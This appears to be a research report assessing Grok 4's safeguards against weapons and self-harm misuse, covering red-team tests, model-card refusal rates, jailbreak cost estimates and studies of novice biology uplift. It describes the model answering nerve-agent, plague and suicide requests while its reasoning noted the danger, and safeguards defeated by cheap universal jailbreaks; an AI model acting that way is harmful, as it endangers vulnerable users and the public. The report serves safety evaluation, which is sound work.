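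The tester deliberately avoided elaborate techniques for defeating safeguards, and the requests included at most a flimsy excuse. The app showed a summary of the model's reasoning before each answer, and these summaries often described the request as dangerous or illegal, but the model answered anyway. Grok 4 could evidently recognise many harmful requests, but xAI had not trained or instructed it firmly enough to refuse them.

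Eleventh Hour did not report how many requests Grok 4 refused, so how often it answered is unknown. But a working safeguard should stop a simple request for a nerve agent nearly every time, so a few failures on such different subjects are good evidence that Grok 4's safeguards were weak at launch.

xAI reacted within days. By 15 July Eleventh Hour had noticed basic keyword filters, which reject messages containing certain words. They seemed to cover chemical weapons, biological weapons and self-harm, but did not stop any of the approaches the tester had used. The next day Eleventh Hour spoke briefly with a member of xAI's safety staff and, as far as the tester could tell, nothing else had changed.

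The tests left out malicious code and advanced biological weapons work. They therefore provide no direct evidence about hacking, and the plague request does not show how the model would have handled a more sophisticated biological project.

### What an answer proves

A safeguard failed each time Grok 4 answered, but the instructions may still have been wrong. Language models state wrong quantities and reaction times as fluently as correct ones, and one bad step can ruin a synthesis. One sign of poor quality was that when the tester asked about plague bacteria, the displayed reasoning had little to do with the task and included a search for xAI's own announcements.

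A correct answer may also add little risk. Eleventh Hour conceded that the nuclear instructions were probably the least serious result, because hardly anyone can get weapons-grade material. But the failure to refuse requests about suicide was dangerous in itself, because a person in crisis needs no laboratory or expertise to act on what the model writes.

### The card's claims in August

The August card reports very different results. xAI wrote requests that showed a clear intent to commit crimes against people, property or society, translated them into several languages, and had another AI model judge whether Grok 4 refused. xAI then repeated the test with jailbreaks in the user's message or in the system prompt.

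| Test | API version | Web version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With a jailbreak in the user's message | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| With a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.01 | Not applicable |
| AgentHarm, without jailbreaks | 0.14 | Not reported |

These are answer rates, so 0.01 means the model answered about 1 request in 100. Because xAI rounds to two decimal places, 0.00 could mean up to 5 answers per 1,000 requests.

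xAI credits much of this result to the system prompt. The company's refusal policy tells Grok 4 to decline requests that clearly show an intent to cause severe harm, with special emphasis on weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons. xAI put this policy into the system prompt together with a warning about jailbreaks, and found that the model reasoned about the policy before answering. Separate AI models act as input filters, rejecting several classes of request, including those about biological and chemical weapons and self-harm.

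According to xAI, the policy in the system prompt enabled Grok 4 to refuse "far more harmful requests". xAI did not publish how often Grok 4 answered such requests without the policy. That figure would have helped show how the product behaved in July, when it may not have had these instructions.

AgentHarm tests whether a model will use tools to carry out harmful tasks such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Grok 4 complied with about one task in seven, even when nobody tried to trick it with a jailbreak. xAI describes AgentHarm as a test with and without jailbreaks, but reports only the result without them. These results matter most for hacking, where xAI had no special filter, but the model card does not show how many of the tasks Grok 4 accepted were cybercrime.

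The main answer rates also cover only English. In November 2025, xAI disclosed that a mistake in its settings had limited the refusal tests in earlier cards to that language. With all six languages included, the two configurations of Grok 4.1 answered 5 and 7 per cent of the harmful requests. Grok 4 might have done better or worse than Grok 4.1, but the August figures don't show how it responded to harmful requests in other languages, such as Russian or Arabic.

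xAI reports no red-teaming of the safeguards either. It added jailbreaks to a fixed set of requests, whereas a skilled attacker watches what fails and adapts. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman points out that if users can easily find one attack that works on nearly everything, it hardly matters how many others the model resists.

The card's answer rates are for the August versions of Grok 4. They don't contradict Eleventh Hour's July results, because xAI had six weeks to make changes. xAI admits that "previous generations of Grok" were willing to facilitate serious crimes, but doesn't discuss how Grok 4 behaved at launch. According to the paragraph xAI deleted from the card, the UK AI Security Institute considered the unprotected model a plausible biological and chemical risk. If the July product had almost no working safeguards, its users had access to something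 close to that model.

### The limit of 1 in 20

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which has the same date as the card, sets one numerical limit on misuse. xAI's condition for deploying a system is that it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The card's answer rates of 0 to 1 per cent are far below that, so it would be easy to conclude that Grok 4 passed. xAI never says that it did, and the figures seem to come from different tests.

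The limit refers to an internal set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which xAI developed with SecureBio. The card's answer rates are for requests about many kinds of crime, all with obvious criminal intent, which a restricted biology question need not show. For example, a legitimate researcher might well ask for detailed help with certain laboratory work on animal viruses, which the framework restricts. A model could therefore refuse requests with obvious criminal intent and still answer many restricted biology questions.

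It is also unclear under what conditions the limit applies. Stein-Perlman noticed that xAI does not say whether the limit includes jailbreaks. xAI also does not say whether the limit counts requests that the filters would have blocked, although the reference to deploying a "system" suggests that it measures the model and filters together. The framework lets xAI's models answer some dangerous requests if the information is easy to find online, but xAI doesn't explain whether these requests count as restricted. The limit probably doesn't cover Grok 4's 14 per cent on AgentHarm, which is nearly three times the limit, because AgentHarm is not a biology or chemistry test.

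The first published figures that seem directly relevant to restricted questions were for Grok 4.1. xAI tested that model's input filter on requests for restricted knowledge and reported how many it missed.

| Requests | Missed by the filter | Missed when the request included an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology | 3% | 20% |
| Restricted chemistry | 0% | 12% |

Under attack, both rates are well above 5 per cent. The model can still refuse a request that the filter misses, so the final answer rate could be lower. But xAI's policy is for the model to refuse requests with clear criminal intent, and the model may well answer a technical question that shows none. xAI called this filter new and more robust, so the one protecting Grok 4 in August probably missed more.

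xAI did not treat the framework's other numerical limit, on dishonesty, as binding. About a week after publishing it, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model whose own card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent, against a limit of 50. The misuse limit reappeared with the same wording in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December.

In its August framework, xAI also claims that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests" even without training data about safety. Eleventh Hour's results are hard to reconcile with this claim, at least for Grok 4.

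### A chemical weapons request after the card

About a week after the card appeared, Stein-Perlman asked Grok 4 directly for instructions for making a nerve agent, and the model complied. By the time he published this, the same request no longer worked. After some quick testing, he thought xAI was now filtering certain words and that the model itself sometimes refused requests it recognized as harmful.

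He could not see how to reconcile the first result with xAI's answer rates. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if Grok 4 had answered only 1 per cent of such requests, a single attempt would have succeeded one time in a hundred. He does not say how many attempts he made, but he described the request as one the model still complied with, rather than as a lucky exception.

Stein-Perlman suggested that xAI's test requests might be unrealistic, perhaps because they all openly stated a wish to do harm. The card supports this, since xAI chose requests that demonstrated clear intent. Someone who asks how to make a nerve agent without giving a reason has not shown clear intent, so the request could fall outside both the test and the refusal policy. Grok 4 could have answered it and still received a perfect score on the test.

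An unrepresentative test can't explain why the filters failed, though. Under the framework, the steps that xAI's filters should block include producing the most strictly controlled chemical weapons, such as the best-known nerve agents. The filters screen by topic, so the user's stated intent should not have mattered.

Stein-Perlman might also have used a different version of Grok 4 from the ones in the card, as he doesn't name the product he tested. But xAI tested both the API and the web version, and wrote that it had deployed its biology and chemistry filters "across all product surfaces", so any public version should have had them.

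Uneven deployment fits the timing better. xAI apparently added instructions against misuse to Grok's system prompt in late August and later published them. If xAI ran its tests with these instructions before every user's version had them, the low answer rates it reported could be accurate even though the nerve agent request still worked. The filters could also have reached some users late, in which case the card described some protections as already in place before all of the public had them. Alternatively, the filters may have been running everywhere and missed the request. Nothing xAI has published rules this out.

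### Later tests of Grok 4

Most later tests cover newer Grok models, but a few include Grok 4. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compiled results from HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark on which 1 is the best possible score. As of early November 2025, Grok 4 had scored 0.40 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, which was the lowest score of the six models listed. DeepSeek R1 had scored 0.47, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.65 and GPT-5 0.98. Grok 4 was also last on SimpleSafetyTests, but with a much better score of 0.92.

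HarmBench covers more than weapons and hacking. It also includes subjects such as misinformation, where xAI may deliberately refuse fewer requests than other companies do, so the low score doesn't show that Grok 4 answered most requests about nerve agents. The Future of Life Institute also doesn't say when Stanford tested the model, which may have lacked some of the August safeguards. Even so, Grok 4 did much worse on this public set than on xAI's private one.

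xAI itself later published a less flattering result. For its April 2026 card, xAI used an automated tool that builds detailed scenarios and puts pressure on a model to misbehave. Grok 4 cooperated with misuse in 19 per cent of the chat scenarios and in 16 per cent of those where it acted as an agent. xAI designed the scenarios to be difficult, so higher rates than in August are no surprise. But they show how little an answer rate of 0.00 on simple requests reveals about a longer and more persistent attempt.

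In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, judged Grok's handling of mental health topics dangerous and warned that it could reinforce harmful thinking. The review assessed Grok as a product and did not test Grok 4's answers about weapons. It does suggest that help with self-harm, the category that had worried Eleventh Hour most in July, was still a problem half a year later.

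### Newer models, and tests that disagree

xAI's own refusal results stayed good in most of its later cards, but its AgentHarm results did not steadily improve.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | AgentHarm tasks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 0% (English only) | 14% |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | 0% (English only) | 8–10% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 5–7% | 4–14% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 0% | 30% |
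| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 0.9% | Not reported |

xAI placed a safety prompt ahead of every Grok 4 Fast conversation, so that business customers could add their own instructions but not replace it. Yet Grok 4.20 accepted about twice as many harmful AgentHarm tasks as Grok 4. In the April audit, it also cooperated with misuse in 32 per cent of scenarios where the system prompt encouraged it, compared with 16 per cent for Grok 4. xAI explained this as a side effect of making the model better at following system prompts, which can contain a malicious customer's instructions as well as a safety policy.

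Outside researchers' results for the newer models vary greatly with the kind of test. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models 141 questions about designing proteins. The questions came in sets of three that differed mainly in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous organism, or one linked to a toxin or a strictly controlled pathogen. The researchers scored each model with Youden's J, here the share of high-risk questions refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh in overall refusal rate. Its safeguards were good at distinguishing levels of risk when the requests described them openly, but the test did not include attempts to disguise harmful requests.

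*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but concealed a biological hazard in the attached data. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models correctly refused about 13 per cent of these tasks when simply asked to do the work. The figure rose to between 14.5 and 19.6 per cent when they were asked to judge whether the tasks were safe. The study tested Grok 4.20 and 4.3, so the model that did best on undisguised questions was among those that missed most of the disguised tasks.

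FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks Grok 4.5 as the most vulnerable of the four models tested. An attack that worked against it in every field, including chemical, biological and cyber threats, cost $58 to develop. For the two best-protected models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, FAR.AI found no such attack and put the likely cost above $14,000.

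xAI, by contrast, reported that Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73 per cent of the requests in its standard set of jailbreaks. The two findings are compatible, because the average over many known attacks can be very low even if a few others work almost every time. An attacker needs only one that works. The answer rates of 0 to 1 per cent under attack in the August 2025 card have the same weakness, so they do not show that a determined user would have failed.

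The best independent result for any Grok model came on 1 September 2026. LatchBio tested Grok 4.6 on BioSecBench-Refusal and found it the best model it had tested at refusing disguised hazards while still doing routine research. According to xAI, Grok 4.6 refused 59.2 per cent of hazardous tasks and completed 64.8 per cent of routine ones. This was far better than earlier Grok models had done, but the refusal rate was well below the 100 per cent xAI had reported on its own tests of dangerous biology and chemistry requests.

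LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model's own reasoning about the task rather than from filters. That is a considerable change from August 2025, when xAI singled out its filters as the additional protection for biology and chemistry. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI says it uses such filters only "on some deployment surfaces".

The version of Grok 4.6 that LatchBio tested was also much better at this than earlier versions it had examined. xAI had substantially changed how the model responded to dangerous requests without renaming it. Tests of Grok 4 from July, August and November 2025 are hard to compare for the same reason.

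## Do high test scores mean real help to an attacker?

Someone who got past Grok 4's safeguards would have had access to a model that beat virologists on a written test, but the test didn't measure whether that person could do anything in a laboratory that they couldn't have done with a search engine. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources. xAI reported no study of people working with Grok 4, and observers in July had no such study either.

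### What the biology tests measure

Ho and Berg, who reviewed eight AI companies' biological risk tests, questioned LAB-Bench as well as the quiz-like WMDP. LAB-Bench is closer to a researcher's daily work, but its designers did not set out to measure dangerous skills. In its ProtocolQA section, for example, the model must find errors that the question writers put into published protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the mistakes people make, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

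They consider VCT much more informative than the other two tests, because its questions often depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by experience and rarely write down. Grok 4's most striking result was on VCT, the most relevant of the three tests.

A low score on such a test is much easier to interpret than a high one. A model that cannot diagnose a failed experiment won't help anyone fix it, but a person using one that can still has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the right one. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out. They thought this uncertainty largely justified Anthropic's decision to add protections to Claude Opus 4. The same reasoning supports xAI's filters for Grok 4, even though the model's scores proved little about how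 much it would help an attacker in practice.

### The case that models already lower the barrier

In the August card, xAI cites *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments underestimate the danger because they assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge that a model cannot pass on in text.

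The reply in the blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) depends partly on its definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that people can't easily put into words. Under this definition, knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. The post then divides a technical project into "elements of success", such as obtaining materials and performing procedures, and argues that a language model can describe each of them.

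Brent and McKelvey support this with the case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training, but he taught himself difficult chemistry largely from the internet and worked through unexpected problems. They consider what he did more complex than the cell culture and molecular biology involved in work with animal viruses.

They also held long conversations with three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and report that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Grok 4 is newer than these models, so if the argument is right, it had probably passed the relevant level of ability too.

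The Breivik case is good evidence that a determined amateur can sometimes succeed without a teacher. It is weaker evidence about AI, because he succeeded years before such models existed. We also can't infer much from one success about how many people tried something similar and failed. Brent and McKelvey themselves judged the advice the models gave in the conversations, but no novice tried to follow it in a laboratory, and no comparison group tried to find the same information online.

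### Hands and materials

The main objection to their argument is that some skills are physical, and multiple-choice questions generally don't test them. Ho and Berg call this somatic tacit knowledge. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology, made a related point in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. He said that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and waiting. A textbook alone can't teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change in the next one.

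Others think this barrier is lower than it looks. Ho and Berg note that virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, and they and their co-authors have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

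Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg say that making synthetic viruses also takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. A model can suggest suppliers or cheaper equipment, but it can't provide the equipment itself. However, many people already have access to a laboratory through their work.

### Two studies of novices

Arguments of this kind can't show how large the effect is. Two studies from February 2026 tried to measure it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested novices on biology problems at a computer.

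| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates | 57 biology novices: 10 mostly from the humanities and social sciences, 47 with technical training |
| Work | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Eight sets of written and coding tasks, up to 13 hours for the longest |
| Comparison | Internet plus AI (77 people) against internet only (76) | AI access against internet only |
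| Models | Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others |
| Grok | Blocked | Not among the models named in the text |
| Main result | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Over 17% correct with AI, about 5% without |
| Uncertainty | Risk ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |

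So neither study shows how useful Grok 4 was. The models they used were its closest rivals at the time, and so the best substitute available.

### In the laboratory

The nonprofit Active Site ran the laboratory trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025, a span that includes the whole period in which Grok 4 was public without a model card. The tasks imitated the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a virus that does not cause disease. Participants received safety training and a list of goals, but had to find the methods themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models' safety classifiers were off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

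The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three. With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at such a low success rate, their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study could still rule out the large effect that many people expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 27 per cent of people with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 per cent of those without it. The 95 per cent interval around the AI group's actual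 result was about 2 to 13 per cent.

The smaller measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one.

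Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had a similar design. Employees with no laboratory experience tried to genetically modify bacteria, either with a reasoning model or with the internet alone. The pilot had ten participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

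### At the computer

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift. With AI, novices' share of correct answers rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, roughly three and a half times as high. They describe these novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

On VCT, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with AI, while virologists scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with AI also beat the experts on a test about handling human pathogens (41.3 per cent to 31.0), but scored lower than the experts on a test about molecular biology techniques (25.3 per cent to 32.5).

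These comparisons come from a small group. Only ten people took the written tests, including VCT, and each alternated between working with and without AI. Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better than an average novice at getting useful answers from them.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI help. The best model scored 60.5 per cent on LAB-Bench by itself, while novices with AI scored 42.2 per cent. A model's score is therefore a poor estimate of what a beginner will achieve with it, even on the same written test.

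AI gave participants no measurable advantage on a long virology design task. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that finding it would have been the hardest part. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks may have come from finding and sorting information, which a persistent person can often do without AI.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They inferred this from participants' notes, mostly with automated labelling. The labelling found mentions of AI refusals from 25 per cent of participants with AI, but also from 22 per cent of those in the internet condition, who weren't supposed to use it. The 89.6 per cent figure is therefore not very reliable. Still, safeguards don't seem to have stopped most participants from working on these tasks, which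 included plenty of legitimate biology.

### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks help reconcile the two results. A written test describes the problem in technical language and often lists the possible answers, whereas a novice in a laboratory may see only that the cells look wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners often don't know what to ask next or when to distrust a reply.

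In the laboratory trial, people also had to complete several tasks in a row to count as successful. More than two thirds of the AI group managed cell culture, but some people failed at each further task. In the computer study, a mistake usually affected only one question.

The models also gave a lot of bad advice, so poor manual skill may not fully explain the rest. Joe Torres, a senior author on the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

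*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right DNA pieces and a suitable method, which they could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them produced the correct DNA, so the laboratory work looked like the main obstacle.

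But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people had combined the right pieces with a workable method in their last attempt. The 12 who succeeded make up 41 per cent of those 29, compared with 21 per cent of the 56. The people who chose correctly may have been more careful in general, so we can't assume that the others would have done as well with better advice. And 17 of the 29 still failed. Both explanations therefore seem right: wrong answers stopped many people before their laboratory skills mattered, and laboratory work stopped many of the rest.

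### What this implies for Grok 4

Hong and colleagues chose the models for their laboratory trial partly because those models had outscored virologists on VCT. Novices who used them were still no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices who didn't. Grok 4's high VCT score is therefore not enough to show that it could have guided a beginner through making a virus.

There is also some reason to doubt that Grok 4 would have done better than its rivals in that laboratory. Some of the worst advice in the trial was about assembling DNA, and Grok 4 was weak at related cloning problems. It was very poor at reading scientific figures. About 60 per cent of the trial's AI users uploaded images, and a model that misreads figures may also misread a photograph of a failed experiment.

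Grok 4 would probably have given a novice about as much help as the models in the trial. It would likely have made the early steps faster and cell culture somewhat easier, but raised the chance of finishing everything only modestly, if at all. The benefit could be larger, since the pooled estimate ranges up to 2.6 times. In August, xAI claimed that leading models significantly lower the barrier to making biological weapons. That claim was stronger than this evidence supports for novices, and xAI's more cautious November wording fits the evidence better.

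None of this makes xAI's filters unnecessary. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the card, so xAI could not have relied on them. In an essay for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, another of the trial's senior authors, explained that companies can't run such a trial before each release. This one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was under way. He recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

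The trial is much less reassuring about later models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly written questions better. Grok 4.20 was much better than Grok 4 at cloning problems and figure reading, so it might well have helped the same novices more.

### Skilled and persistent attackers

Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so we can infer very little from their results about trained biologists. Trained biologists could carry out correct advice and would notice more of the bad advice, but they also have less to learn, so it isn't obvious whether they would benefit more or less than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that the most relevant users may include experts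 from neighbouring fields, because a model can fill particular gaps in their knowledge.

The evidence on how much AI helps experts comes from written plans. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 when they planned a catastrophic biological scenario with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even the best plans were not fully workable. Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with experts in a laboratory. Righetti considers such trials essential but much harder to organise, partly because success is hard to define when the work is new.

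VCT may be a better guide to how much a model would help experts than to how much it would help novices. Its questions are ones a working virologist would ask, in the language of the field. A model that is good at diagnosing clearly described laboratory problems is most useful to someone who can describe them clearly. Grok 4's score is more worrying when the user is someone like that, but no study has measured how much the model would add to what such users already know.

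An attacker's persistence is also hard to reproduce in a trial. Participants in the laboratory trial had 156 hours over 39 sessions and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. Apart from an hourly wage and a completion bonus, they had little reason to learn to use the models well, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image. An attacker could spend a year on the project, compare answers from several models, or connect a model to specialised biology software. But the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and most of the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. The trial could therefore overstate or understate the real risk, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.
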